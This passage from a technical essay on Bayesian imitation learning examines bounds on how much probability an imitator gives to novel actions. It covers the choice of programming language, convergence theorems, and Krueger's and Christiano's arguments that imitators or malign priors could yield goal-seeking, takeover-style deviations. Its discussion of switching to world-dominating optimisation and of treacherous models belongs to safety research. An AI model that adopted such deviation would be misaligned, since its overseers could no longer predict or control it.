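The last step of the proof turns a bound on probabilities into a bound on divergence. For every sequence of actions, the probability under π is at most 2^Δ times the probability under the mixture, where Δ now stands for d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(h)). The natural logarithm of the ratio is therefore at most Δ × ln 2. The divergence is the average of this logarithm over the actions that π takes, so it is also at most Δ × ln 2. Cohen and colleagues define the divergence for the sequence of observations that makes it greatest, and the bound covers that sequence because it holds for every sequence of observations.

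The correct conversion multiplies the number of bits by ln 2, but the formula in the theorem divides by log 2. With 29 bits, multiplying gives 20.1 nats and dividing gives 41.8. The theorem is still true, since anything below 20.1 is also below 41.8, but its bound is about twice as large as the one the proof supports. Cohen and colleagues seem to use natural logarithms, since elsewhere in the paper they convert a divergence of 10 into odds by computing e^10, or about 22,026. If the logarithms were to base 2, log 2 would equal 1 and the formula would give the number of bits.

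### Does the answer depend on the programming language?

Every K in these formulas depends on the choice of universal machine, or in practice, of programming language. Changing the language can shift K by a constant, which theorists often ignore. Hutter informally counts 100, and perhaps even 2^30, as a constant "of reasonable size". But a shift of 100 bits changes the probability by a factor of about 10^30, which could turn 2 in a billion into something far too small to matter.

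An estimate of 29 bits is probably optimistic for an ordinary programming language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives a two-line Python program that prints zeros forever. It has about twenty characters, or roughly 150 bits in a plain-text encoding. A search tree with Bayes' rule would take thousands of bits. If Δ is 2,000 bits, the theorem guarantees only that the divergence is below about 1,400 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 10^−602. A more compact language would give a stronger guarantee, but the theorem doesn't determine which language to use.

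A contrived language can also raise the probability of a novel action. Suppose we take any universal language and put one extra bit in front of every program. If the bit is 0, the computer runs the rest as usual. If it is 1, the computer runs the rest until a lawyer demands a contract, and from then on it sends every document that anyone requests. The new language can still express everything the old one could, and every ordinary program is only one bit longer. But half of the prior weight now belongs to programs that start with 1. Each of these has a twin that starts with 0 and makes the same predictions until the lawyer writes, so the programs that start with 1 still hold exactly half of the weight when the lawyer's email arrives. The imitator therefore gives at least 50% to sending the contract, however many discount requests it has seen.

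In another contrived language, programs that start with 1 can describe only people like Lenient and Strict, who never change. All other programs must start with a million zeros. This language is also universal, and the theorem holds for it, but describing a version of Lenient who switches takes about a million extra bits, so the guaranteed probability is less than 10^−301,000.

Neth calls a machine "gruesome", after Goodman's *grue*, if a string of ten zeros followed by ones is simpler on it than a string of only zeros. Neth objects that Solomonoff's theory gives no principled reason to prefer a "natural" machine.

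This objection weakens the numerical estimates more than the claim that some probability is left over, because no change of language can reduce that probability to zero. But an engineer can't determine from the theorem alone whether the probability is one half, 2 in a billion or 10^−301,000. Anyone who wants a definite figure has to defend a choice of language, and Cohen and colleagues' remark that d is small makes sense only for languages in which ordinary code is short.

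If a designer chooses a language in which switches take more bits to describe, the imitator will be slower to recognise a real change in a person's behaviour. In the earlier takeover example, each refused discount multiplied the odds of the switching model over Lenient by four, so each refusal is worth two bits of evidence. The table assumes that the switching model is exactly Δ bits longer than Lenient.

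| Extra bits for the switch (Δ) | Initial weight relative to Lenient | Cost in nats | Refusals before the switching model catches up with Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 6.9 | 5 |
| 29 | 1 in 537 million | 20.1 | 15 |
| 100 | about 1 in 10^30 | 69.3 | 50 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 10^301 | 693 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10^301,030 | 693,147 | 500,000 |

The weight falls exponentially with Δ, while the delay grows only linearly. A designer could therefore make the leftover probability tiny and still have an imitator that adapts within fifty emails. But ordinary behaviour also depends on many conditions. The representative may offer larger discounts at the end of the quarter, or write more formally to banks. If the language adds a hundred bits for every condition, an accurate description of her becomes much longer, and the imitator learns her ordinary habits more slowly. The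 designer would have to know her history in advance to add the extra bits only to conditions that have never yet held.

### The convergence reply

According to Neth, the standard defence of Solomonoff's theory is that the choice of language stops mattering in the long run. Any universal machine can simulate any other, so each machine's prior gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other's gives it. Anything with probability zero under one prior therefore has probability zero under the other. By a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962, the largest disagreement between the two priors about the probability of any future event then shrinks to zero as data accumulate, except on a set of sequences that has probability zero.

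Neth accepts this for the sake of argument but points out that it doesn't guarantee agreement in the short run. After any finite number of green emeralds, two priors may still disagree about the next one.

Novel actions pose a further difficulty because the theorem limits only disagreement about what will happen. Two imitators can agree about that and still disagree about what would happen if a lawyer wrote. Suppose one imitator uses an ordinary language and the other uses the language with the extra bit. Both predict the incoming emails as well as the replies, and after years of discount requests both assign a probability of one in a million to a lawyer demanding a contract. If the demand comes, the second imitator assigns a probability of at least one half to the representative complying, and the first assigns almost none. But neither can assign more than one in a million to the combined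 event "a lawyer demands a contract and the representative sends it", so their probabilities for it can't differ by more than that. The predictions converge because both imitators come to assign very little probability to a lawyer writing, and if one does write, they disagree about the reply as much as they did at the start.

Neth argues that the convergence reply conflicts with the way defenders of Solomonoff's prior usually answer another objection, that the prior is uncomputable. They answer that people and machines can use computable approximations. But two computable approximations need not converge. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some sequence that a computer can generate, and a different computable prior may give that sequence a positive probability.

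A simple case shows how this prevents convergence. One observer treats every symbol as the toss of a fair coin, another is certain that every symbol will be 0, and the data are an endless series of zeros. The first observer gives the whole series probability zero. However much data the two see, the first predicts each new zero with a probability of one half, and the second predicts it with certainty. Neth also cites a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one prior allows something that another rules out, the first must give a positive probability to their disagreement growing towards its maximum as both learn from the same evidence.

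A defender of Solomonoff's theory could restrict it to approximations that assign zero probability to the same events. Neth replies that these would all rule out some of the same computable sequences from the start, which is the kind of assumption the universal prior was meant to avoid. The defender must either give up guaranteed convergence, and with it the answer to language dependence, or keep an ideal that nobody can use.

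The second option is less of a problem for the argument about imitators than for Solomonoff's own programme, because Cohen and colleagues use the ideal only as a warning. But their result must also hold for imitators that a computer can run, and they show this only in the limit of unlimited computing time. At any finite time, an approximation may not yet have run a program that tests for a lawyer's demand, and the lower bound then doesn't apply to it. Two approximations of the same mixture could give quite different probabilities to sending the contract, and one of those probabilities could be zero.

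## Why does more training data not remove it?

Even with more training data, a Bayesian imitator can keep giving a small probability to an action the demonstrator never takes. If the demonstrator's true policy is in the model class, the imitator's total error over an endless sequence of the demonstrator's actions is guaranteed to be finite. But this small probability adds almost nothing to the total, so the guarantee doesn't rule it out. The guarantee also doesn't set a time by which the errors must end, and it holds only while the demonstrator chooses the actions.

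### The convergence theorem

Let μ be the representative's true policy, and K(μ) the length in bits of its shortest program. In Hutter's form, the theorem is

Σ_t E[ KL(μ ‖ ξ) at step t ] ≤ K(μ) × ln 2

The sum runs over every action she will ever take, and E is the average over the histories she might produce. A sum of infinitely many terms can be finite only if the terms shrink towards zero. With the earlier limit of 693 nats for a thousand-bit policy, the error over the first million actions averages at most 0.0007 nats per action.

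Solomonoff published the original version of this bound in 1978 for sequences of zeros and ones, using the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities as the error. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) limits the total error to half of K(μ) × ln 2, plus a constant. The choice of error measure matters little, since *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) states the bound for KL divergence and several other distances.

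The proof is short if the representative is perfectly predictable, so that her true model gives probability 1 to everything she does.

1. Her true model has a prior weight of 2^−K. It gives her first n actions a probability of 1, so the mixture gives them a probability of at least 2^−K, however large n is.
2. Let p_t be the probability that the mixture gives to her action at step t, just before she takes it. The product of all the p_t is the probability of the whole sequence, so it never falls below 2^−K. Taking logarithms gives Σ −ln p_t ≤ K × ln 2.
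3. For any probability p, 1 − p is at most −ln p. Therefore Σ (1 − p_t) ≤ K × ln 2.

1 − p_t is the total probability that the imitator gave at step t to actions the human did not take. The sum of these probabilities over infinitely many steps is less than K × ln 2.

Even if she is not perfectly predictable, Sterkenburg's bound limits the mixture's excess log loss over her true policy to K × ln 2 on every history. The average of this excess is the total KL divergence, so the same limit applies to that. Measured by Hellinger distance, the total error on a single history exceeds K × ln 2 by more than 20 with probability at most e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000.

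### What the total allows

Nobody knows K for a human being. If it is a billion bits, about 125 megabytes, the total error may reach 693 million nats. If the representative is predictable, the imitator can give her actual action a probability of one half or less up to a billion times, because each occasion adds at least ln 2 nats to the total error. Someone who writes 100 emails on each of 250 working days a year writes a million in forty years, so the theorem would not rule out an imitator that gets every email of her career wrong.

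This is far too pessimistic about ordinary behaviour, because the past usually contains much of the information needed to predict the future. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, illustrate the point with a sequence that repeats one complicated image of 512 by 512 pixels. The image takes about 6.3 million bits to describe, so the original theorem allows about 4.4 million nats of error. Any sensible predictor would expect the same image again after seeing it a few times. They prove that after l observations the remaining expected error is at most

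[ K(μ | past) + K(l) ] × ln 2

plus a constant. K(μ | past) is the length of the shortest program for the true policy when the program can read the past. For the repeated image, it is tiny after one observation. For the representative, ten years of emails contain most of what an imitator needs to predict her replies about discounts. They don't contain the information about how she would answer a lawyer, and this information remains in K(μ | past) however many discount requests she answers.

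Chernov and colleagues point out that, even with this improved bound, there can be no useful guarantee of the mixture's accuracy at any particular time, because the mixture covers every computable policy. For a simple class, such as repeated tosses of one coin, the typical error after n tosses is of the order of 1/√n. But the universal class includes demonstrators that follow one habit for a million steps and then change. Chernov and colleagues construct such a case for every l, using a sequence of l zeros followed by ones forever. A program that reads the past can count the zeros, so it needs only a few more instructions to continue correctly. The mixture still gives the first 1 a probability of only about 2^−K(l), and loses about K(l) × ln 2 nats at that step.

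The theorem also does not weight errors by the harm they do. Hutter also proves a version for decisions, in which each wrong prediction is assigned a loss between 0 and 1, so leaking a client's contract can count for no more than misjudging a discount.

The leftover probability adds very little to any of these totals. If the imitator gives 2 in a billion to sending the contract and the representative refuses, her refusal adds about 2 billionths of a nat. Because the total is finite, such leftovers can't stay equally large at infinitely many new events. This would be true even without a finite total, because only finitely many events have descriptions below a given length. For example, at most 2^30 events, about a billion, can have a complexity of exactly 30 bits.

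### Who chooses the actions

The theorem averages over histories in which the representative chooses every action, so she must write every reply herself. The emails she receives can come from anyone, including a lawyer who has never written before, because the inequality in the proof holds for any incoming messages.

Suppose the assistant has taken over and answers the lawyer, "I'll look for the contract now." The representative would write this with a probability of one in a million, so whatever follows has a weight of one in a million in the average. If the imitator's next prediction is wrong by 20 nats, the error adds 0.00002 nats to the expected total. If she would never write that sentence, the later error adds nothing. Chernov and colleagues note that the universal predictor can predict very badly after a past that is atypical of the true policy, and that such pasts barely affect the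 expected total because they are rare.

They are rare only while the demonstrator is choosing the actions. A system that chooses its own actions can make them common, and more recordings of the demonstrator do not extend the theorem to the histories the system creates.

### A run of refusals

A sequence of identical actions shows the effect of more data more precisely. Suppose the representative has refused n requests for documents in a row, with each refusal recorded as 1 and sending the document recorded as 0. How probable is a 0 next?

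Laplace's rule treats the requests as it treats sunrises. It assumes that each request has the same unknown probability θ of being refused. The probability of n refusals is the average of θ^n over all values of θ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n + 1), and the probability of n + 1 refusals is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second probability by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the probability of another refusal, so the probability of a 0, meaning no refusal, is 1/(n + 2).

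Hutter shows that the universal mixture's probability of a 0 after n ones is 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor. The lower bound comes from models that print n ones and then switch to a 0, which take K(n) extra bits, plus a constant, to describe.

The upper bound holds because a sequence can have its first 0 in only one place. The probabilities that the mixture assigns in advance to "n ones, then a 0", summed over all n, are therefore at most 1. A program can approximate these probabilities from below, and any such assignment of probabilities to numbers gives n at most a constant times 2^−K(n). To get the probability of a 0 after n ones, we divide by the probability of n ones. The mixture gives an endless run of ones a substantial probability because a very short program prints it, so this division changes the bound only by a constant factor.

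K(n) can be much smaller for a round number than for its neighbours. The estimates below use a code of log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits for an ordinary number n, and apply the same code to the exponent for a power of two. They leave out constant factors. A shorter description of n would make the mixture's probabilities larger.

| Refusals so far | Laplace's rule | Universal mixture, at exactly this number | Universal mixture, at a typical number of similar size |
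|---|---|---|---|
| 2^20 (about a million) | 1 in a million | 1 in 370 | 1 in 420 million |
| 2^100 | 1 in 10^30 | 1 in 4,400 | 1 in 10^34 |
| 2^1000 | 1 in 10^301 | 1 in 99,000 | 1 in 10^307 |

At most moments, the universal mixture is at least roughly as confident as Laplace's rule that she will refuse again, but at a few simple moments it is enormously less confident. It still predicts better over a whole run of refusals, because the probabilities it gives to a 0 have a finite sum even if the run never ends. Under Laplace's rule, those probabilities add up to about 13 over the first million requests and about 693 over the first 2^1000.

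Hutter calls the simple moments "magic numbers" and admits the result looks odd. In its defence, he mentions the software failures that people expected on 1 January 2000. He also notes that a predictor often doesn't know when a sequence began, so it must average over the possible starting points, which smooths out the peaks. If a million starting points are equally likely, the average probability of a 0 is at most about one in a million, again up to a constant factor.

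This smoothing helps only against switches that depend on a count, so it doesn't affect the earlier lower bound of 2^−29, where the event is a lawyer's demand.

### Do the simple new events run out?

More data can reduce the leftover probability because simple events stop being unprecedented. Once lawyers have written, for example, "a lawyer has written" is no longer unprecedented, and the events that remain may take longer to describe, which means a larger K(E). To illustrate this, Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest unprecedented event of your last month with the simplest one of your second month of life. Apart from the search threshold in Theorem 1, the amount of data affects their bound only through this growth in K(E).

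Let m(t) be the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened at step t but will happen later. By the paper's Proposition 2, m(t) grows more slowly in any environment than every computable function f that tends to infinity. The following proof assumes that f never decreases.

1. "The history is now T steps long" happens for the first time at step T, whatever else goes on. Its complexity is K(T) plus a constant. It is therefore enough to find a number T that is larger than t and has a short description.
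2. For each whole number k, let T_k be the first step at which f reaches 2^k. A program can find T_k by computing f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on. It needs only k and the program for f, so K(T_k) is at most 2 log₂ k + c, where c doesn't depend on k.
3. For a given t, choose the smallest k for which 2^k is greater than f(t). Since f has not reached 2^k by step t, T_k lies after t. This k is at most log₂ f(t) + 1.
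4. Therefore m(t) ≤ 2 log₂(log₂ f(t) + 1) + c, with the constant from the first step now included in c. The right-hand side is smaller than f(t) once f(t) is large enough.

When f(t) is a million, for instance, the logarithmic part of the bound is less than 9 bits. Cohen and colleagues cite a theorem from Zvonkin and Levin's *The Complexity of Finite Objects* for this step.

The complexity m(t) eventually passes every limit because, for any given length, only finitely many events have a shorter program. But no computable function can give a time by which it will have passed each limit. Suppose a computable rule gives a lower bound f(t) on the number of bits needed for every event still to come after t steps. If the bound is always correct and never decreases, it must eventually stop rising. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) describes the corresponding function for strings,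 the smallest complexity found at or beyond a given string, as growing "incredibly slowly".

The obstacle is a version of Berry's paradox. The phrase "the smallest number that nobody can define in under twelve words" has fewer than twelve words, yet it seems to define the number. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) uses the same idea to show that Kolmogorov complexity, K, is uncomputable and has no unbounded computable lower bound. If such a bound existed, a short program could use it to search for the first number whose K is provably above a billion bits. That program would itself be a short description of the number, which contradicts the bound.

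Proposition 2 is weaker as a practical warning than it sounds, because the simple event may be very far in the future. If f(t) is log₂ log₂ t, then T_3 is step 2^256, or about 10^77. The representative will write perhaps a million emails, so the proposition doesn't guarantee her imitator even one simple new event within her career. Whether one occurs that soon is an empirical question. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, whose developers keep finding unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. This is better evidence for their concern than the clock, although it doesn't show how quickly the new events become more complex.

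### Imitators without a clock or with fixed habits

The proof uses only the length of the history, so a designer might hide that length from the imitator. A model that receives only the latest fifty messages can't switch at the millionth message, so the proof of Proposition 2 fails. If messages also have a limited length, only finitely many windows of fifty messages are possible, and a long enough record could in principle include them all.

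In practice, training data would never cover every possible window, because there are far more possible windows than emails anyone will send. Even a model that cannot count can detect a lawyer's demand within a window, so the switching-model argument still applies to it. Time is also hard to hide because emails carry dates, and the first message dated 2027 is an unprecedented event with a very short description.

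An imitator that assumes stable behaviour avoids dependence on time more thoroughly, because none of its candidates changes over time. It can also have guarantees for individual steps. For a model class like Laplace's with a universal prior over θ, Hutter bounds the expected error at step n by K(θ) × ln 2 / n, up to a constant factor. More data therefore reduces the expected error at a rate of at least 1/n.

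But the imitator has to decide which situations are alike. Suppose the representative has answered a thousand discount requests and granted 750 of them. If the imitator counts the lawyer's demand as one more request, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 751/1002, or about 75%, that she will comply. If the imitator keeps a separate count for lawyers, it has no observations and the rule gives 1/2. Both figures are far above the 0.1% in the earlier example with Lenient and Pliable. To give a low figure, the imitator needs a prior belief that representatives protect contracts, which the thousand discount requests do not supply.

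### Collecting data in the new situation

The obvious remedy is to observe what she does when a lawyer writes. One refusal rules out every model that gave a probability of 1 to her sending the contract. A model that gave it a probability of one half loses half its weight relative to a model that gave it a probability of zero. After ten refusals, its relative weight is about a thousandth of what it was.

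Her refusal of the lawyer is only limited evidence that she would refuse a regulator. Suppose the model class contains Lenient, with a weight of 0.999, and two switching models. The first, with a weight of 0.0009, predicts that she complies with any official-sounding demand. The second, with a weight of 0.0001, predicts that she complies only with regulators. Before anyone official has written, the imitator gives a probability of 0.1% to her complying with a regulator. Her refusal of the lawyer eliminates the first switching model, and the probability falls to 0.01%. More refusals to lawyers leave it there, because the second switching model predicts them as well as Lenient does.

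Data about one situation thus inform predictions about another only to the extent that the surviving models treat the two alike. More data about the first can't lower the probability of an action in the second below the weight of the surviving models that distinguish the two and predict that action. The designer can collect her replies to regulators too, and then to courts, journalists and the police. But up to 1,024 conditions can be described in 10 bits, and up to about a million in 20. Conditions also combine. A hundred kinds of request make 4,950 pairs, such as a lawyer and a regulator writing on the same day, and a person may treat a pair differently from either request alone.

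Some situations cannot be staged, such as a demand under a law that no parliament has passed yet. An imitator can also ask the demonstrator what to do when an unfamiliar situation arises. This avoids listing such situations in advance, but she must be available to answer.

### How hard training pushes on a small probability

So far the imitator has been an ideal one that updates its weights exactly. In a network trained to lower its log loss, the loss itself is a further reason that small probabilities remain on actions no human has taken.

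Suppose lawyers' demands do appear in the data, once in every 10,000 emails, and the representative always refuses. The network assigns a 0.1% probability to sending the contract. As before, this adds about 0.001 nats to the loss on each such email, or one ten-millionth of a nat averaged over all emails. Now suppose the network also predicts that she grants 70% of discount requests when she actually grants 75%. That error adds about 0.006 nats per discount request. If nearly all her emails are about discounts, correcting it lowers the average loss about 60,000 times as much as removing the 0.1% probability of sending the contract.

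Training also pushes down the probability of an untaken action more weakly as that probability falls. A language model computes a score for each possible output and makes the output's probability proportional to e raised to that score. When the human does not take an action, the slope of the log loss with respect to that action's score equals the action's current probability, q. A training step therefore lowers the score ten times as much at q = 1% as at q = 0.1%.

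With two actions and a step size of 1, each refusal in the data lowers the score for sending by q and raises the score for refusing by the same amount. For small q, this increases 1/q by about 2. Lowering q from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes about 450 refusals. Reaching 0.01% takes about 5,000 in all, and reaching one in a million takes about 500,000. The probability falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples, much as under Laplace's rule. Real networks adjust shared weights instead of separate scores, and common training methods rescale the steps, so their numbers would differ.

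If no lawyer's demand appears in the data, the loss contains no term for it. Training then changes the probability of sending the contract only as a side effect of what the network learns from other emails, which can raise or lower that probability.

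## Which novel actions receive the weight?

For a given event, such as the lawyer's demand, a switch takes Δ = K(E) + K(π) + d bits, and only K(π), the length of the new policy's program, depends on the policy. The guarantee is therefore stronger for policies with shorter programs. It does not depend on how harmful a policy is or how odd it would look to a colleague.

### Five policies in order of length

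Short Python programs give a rough idea of the order. In the table, h is the list of messages so far and h[-1] is the latest one. The last column assumes eight bits per character.

| Policy after the lawyer writes | Program | Characters | Guaranteed weight relative to an empty reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an empty reply | `return ""` | 9 | 1 |
| Answer "OK" to everything | `return "OK"` | 11 | 1 in 65,536 |
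| Send the latest message back | `return h[-1]` | 12 | 1 in 17 million |
| Answer "Yes" to questions and "No" to anything else | `return "Yes" if "?" in h[-1] else "No"` | 38 | about 1 in 10^70 |
| Search for the actions that maximise a short utility function | a search tree, Bayes' rule and the function | perhaps 400 | about 1 in 10^942 |

The figure of 400 characters is a guess that assumes the program can call an existing model to predict the results of its actions. The ratios are far larger than they would be in a compact language, because plain text uses eight bits even for characters that are easy to guess. A different language could reorder the first three rows, but only a much stranger one would make the search shorter than an empty reply.

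A program that always gives the same output has to contain that output. Always answering "OK" therefore takes a short program, while answering every email with the same 5,000-character apology adds about 40,000 bits in this encoding. A program that copies a message from the history doesn't grow with the message's length, because it only has to point to the text. The imitator can thus give a fairly high probability to a long and elaborate output, provided that the output has appeared before.

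A program that types random letters is also short, but it spreads its probability so thinly that any particular string of twenty letters gets only about 1 part in 10^28 of the program's weight. So the imitator may give some probability to gibberish in general but almost none to any particular string.

Only a few behaviours can receive much weight, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive behaviours sum to at most one. Suppose the lawyer sends 100 requests and the representative grants or refuses each one. There are about 10^30 possible patterns of replies, and at most a thousand of them can each have a probability of one in a thousand or more. "Grant everything", "refuse everything" and "grant every second request" have short programs, but most patterns have no description much shorter than the list of replies itself.

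### Why a human-like reply is still far more probable

The programs that predicted the representative's past emails can already write a polite, sensible refusal, so the imitator doesn't give silence more weight, even though such a refusal would need a very long Python program. Letting one of those programs continue after the lawyer writes takes no extra bits, while adding a switch to silence takes Δ bits. With the earlier figure of 29 bits, a program that simply continues has 537 million times the weight of its version with that particular switch.

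The bound is consistent with this because it sets only a minimum. Cohen and colleagues write that simple inhuman behaviours are "fairly unlikely to appear when sampling directly from the imitator". But many small weights can add up. If a million different pairs of a condition and a policy each added 29 bits to a program's length, the modified programs would together have about 0.2% of the original program's weight.

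Some novel actions can get weight without switching programs. Many ordinary people would defer to a lawyer, and the class also contains models of them, so most of the probability of sending the contract may come from those models. Few models of people predict sending the lawyer's own email back to him again and again, so nearly all of that action's probability has to come from switching programs.

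A switching program can also reuse the program it modifies. A program that answers the lawyer as the representative would answer her own manager would be enormously long if written separately, because it would need to include a model of the representative. If it modifies an existing model of her, it only has to replace the sender's name and run that model as usual. The result might be a fluent, friendly email with the contract attached. The leftover probability can therefore go to actions like this as well as to silence, repetition and copying.

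### Is pursuing a goal simple?

Cohen and colleagues are mainly concerned with the last row of the table. One step in their argument is that policies with nearly the highest possible reward have short descriptions, so an imitator should be especially slow to rule them out in a new situation. Chess shows why the claim about short descriptions is plausible. The rules of chess and an instruction to search every line of play to the end define perfect play, and they fit on a page or two. A description of how a particular grandmaster plays would be longer, because it would have to include her favourite openings, blind spots and habits when short of time.

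The goal must also be short. A program that adds up rewards has only a few instructions, and "maximise the balance of this account" may not need many more. "Keep the clients happy" needs a much longer program unless it can use a concept of happiness from elsewhere. If U is a short utility function with values between 0 and 1, then 1 − U is also a utility function in that range and takes only a few more bits. The weight the imitator is guaranteed to give a policy that pursues a goal is therefore nearly the same as the weight it is guaranteed to give a policy that does everything possible to defeat that goal.

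This step relies on a prior, such as the universal prior, that penalises programs for their length but not their running time. An exhaustive search over 50 steps, with ten possible actions at each, has to consider 10^50 sequences. A model class restricted to programs that run in linear time, as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggested, would exclude such a search. It could include a planner that uses shortcuts, but the shortcuts make the program longer. How simple a competent planner can be under realistic limits on computation is an open question.

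Cohen and colleagues say they have not verified this step empirically. In their experiment, a language model learned to send empty messages, which is simple behaviour whether or not it earns a high reward.

### Krueger's argument about optimal behaviour

If pursuing a goal is so simple, an imitator might infer that the people it imitates are pursuing one. David Krueger raised this possibility in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People plan, so a flexible model trained on their decisions, with a preference for simple explanations, should learn something like their planning, though probably not exactly. For example, a person may look only a certain number of steps ahead, and the model may infer the same kind of planning without that limit. Krueger was quite uncertain how much this matters, and noted that mistakes in imitation might be harmless.

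Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, restate the argument in four steps:

1. "Accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would".
2. An imitator will therefore find that optimal pursuit of X is the simplest description of some of the human actions in its data.
3. In similar contexts it will pursue X optimally, instead of as a human would.
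4. The optimal way to accomplish almost anything involves taking control of humanity and using all available resources.

They reject steps 2 and 3. Against step 2, they point out that no human has ever behaved optimally in the sense that step 4 requires. People who agonise for hours over the wording of a paper are working very hard, but they don't act like an agent that first takes over the world to make sure the paper is good. They think the argument relies on two ideas of competence, because it counts ordinary diligence as optimal in the human data but world domination as optimal when the imitator has to act.

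Simplicity alone isn't enough to keep weight on the hypothesis that the representative is a perfect maximiser. Suppose its program is 500 bits shorter than an accurate model of her, so its prior weight is 2^500 times greater. Suppose also that the accurate model gives each of her emails a probability of 75%, and the maximiser, with some allowance for error, gives each of them 1%. Every email then favours the accurate model by a factor of 75, or 6.2 bits, so the accurate model has more weight after 81 emails.

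Cohen and Hutter argue that step 3 fails even if people act optimally in a few contexts, because a predictor has to account for all of its data. A model in which people act like perfect optimisers in contexts A, B and C but not in most others is "a curiously cumbersome model of the whole dataset".

They also consider a variant that they don't attribute to Krueger. If a small edit turns one explanation into another, belief in the first might increase belief in the second. They answer that an explanation's credibility in machine learning depends on how well it explains the data, not on how well similar explanations do. This answer works only when the two explanations make different predictions about the data. If the representative's limited foresight had never affected any of her emails, "she plans without limit" would fit them as well as "she plans one quarter ahead" and might be shorter.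 Krueger's argument is most plausible in that case, but human limits affect almost all human behaviour, so the case must be rare.

### Does this conflict with the 2024 paper?

Cohen and Hutter also co-wrote the 2024 paper. The cumbersome model they dismiss here is the switching model that the proof of Theorem 1 depends on.

The two papers' conclusions depend on different assumptions about how likely this model is. Krueger's conclusion follows only if optimal behaviour is the leading explanation in some context, or close to it, because an imitator that acts on its own mostly does what its leading models predict. For the 2024 theorem to matter, the switching model only has to be likely enough that the penalty for following it is small enough for a reward-seeking learner to accept. A model can meet this second condition even if it is much too cumbersome to be a leading explanation.

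The table compares the two requirements, assuming that the imitator meets a thousand unprecedented events and switches to the optimising policy at each one with probability exactly 2^−Δ.

| Extra bits for the switch (Δ) | Chance that the imitator ever switches by itself | Penalty for a learner that seeks out the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 in 1,000 | 14 nats |
| 29 | about 1 in 540,000 | 20 nats |
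| 40 | about 1 in a billion | 28 nats |
| 100 | about 1 in 10^27 | 69 nats |
| 2,000 | about 1 in 10^599 | 1,386 nats |

If Δ is 40 bits, both papers' practical conclusions hold. The imitator would almost certainly never switch by itself, but a learner with a limit of 30 nats on its total divergence could switch at the first opportunity. At 2,000 bits, imitation is safer still, and the theorem matters little in practice because a designer could set the limit at several hundred nats and still exclude the switch used in the proof. At 20 bits, the imitator itself begins to look dangerous if the switch would be catastrophic. The papers are therefore compatible, but their practical conclusions both hold only if Δ falls within a certain range, and neither paper estimates Δ.

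The claim that imitation is safe also requires an upper bound on the probability of optimising behaviour, which the theorem doesn't provide. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that this bound is low, and they say only that imitation is "probably" safe.

Krueger's observation may even strengthen the 2024 argument, because a good model of a person already contains a planning procedure. A switching program could reuse that procedure and remove its limits once E has happened, which may take far fewer bits than adding a new search.

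### Models that contain reasoning agents

So far, every switching program has contained its own test for the event. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior also includes models in which intelligent beings choose when to deviate. His argument runs as follows:

1. A model of someone's observations has to specify the laws of a world and also where in that world to read the data. One person's inbox is a tiny part of the universe, so the second specification takes many bits.
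2. Some worlds have very short programs and probably produce intelligent life. Mark Xu's essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules for switching cells on and off can lead to very rich patterns.
3. Beings in such a world could work out that people in other worlds use the universal prior for important decisions. Some of them might want to influence those decisions.
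4. They could arrange an easily located part of their own world so that it reproduces the data that such a predictor will see. Programs that read this part then predict well and gain weight.
5. When a false prediction would serve the beings' interests, they produce one.

Christiano measures the obstacles in bits. If the beings have a one in a thousand chance of carrying out such a plan, the description grows by only ten bits. He thought that these models could plausibly have more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight among programs that do anything interesting. They would then gain on other models, because the beings would imitate only data that matter to someone's decisions, whereas an ordinary model has to pick out the inbox from all the places in its universe.

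This would change which novel actions receive the weight. The five policies in the Python table are there because they are simple, and most of them would be useless. A deviation that intelligent beings had chosen could be complicated, well timed and harmful. It also wouldn't require an unprecedented event, because the program doesn't need a line describing when the deviation occurs.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings also have to locate our world. They may know that they want to imitate an important data stream, but there are so many that they are unlikely to pick the representative's inbox. If restricting attention to important places saves bits, a program can apply that restriction directly and draw its data from a random important place, without any beings. Both programs then need the same number of additional bits to specify this inbox among the important places. The program without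 the beings should therefore be shorter, and nothing in it has a motive to deviate.

The comparison is thus between the length of a definition of "important to someone's decisions" and the length of a program for a world whose inhabitants will come to care about such places and act on it. While debating this with Christiano, Cohen guessed 30 bits for the definition and a total of 96 for the inhabitants, including 18 for life to emerge and 40 for the inhabitants to guess correctly which part of their world the program reads. The difference of 66 bits would make the direct program about 10^20 times as probable. But Cohen's range for the 40-bit item alone ran from 18 to 150 bits, and he lowered his best guess for it to 25 during the same discussion. Christiano thought it extremely likely that the program with the inhabitants was the more probable one. He argued that a civilisation could deliberately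 build a conspicuous pattern, which a program could find more easily than it could define an important decision.

Cohen and Hutter add that if the explanation with the beings really were simpler, we ought to believe it about our own lives. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, an essay by a former sceptic, gives a reason to doubt this. We take for granted that observations reach a thinker who is part of the world. Under the universal prior, which lacks this assumption, the data could as easily come from the inside of a star or from a cloud of dust, so an ordinary model needs extra bits to specify that they come from a decision-maker. The beings are interested only in decision-makers, so their model needs almost no extra bits for this. An ideal predictor could therefore give the explanation with the beings more weight than we should.

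The essay still concludes that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. For it to be malign, the beings' world would have to be simple and produce life fairly early, since specifying a very late time also takes bits. The world would also need enormous computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care a great deal about worlds they can never visit. The essay leaves open whether their physics takes fewer bits to specify than a direct description of a decision-maker.

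### Honest and treacherous models

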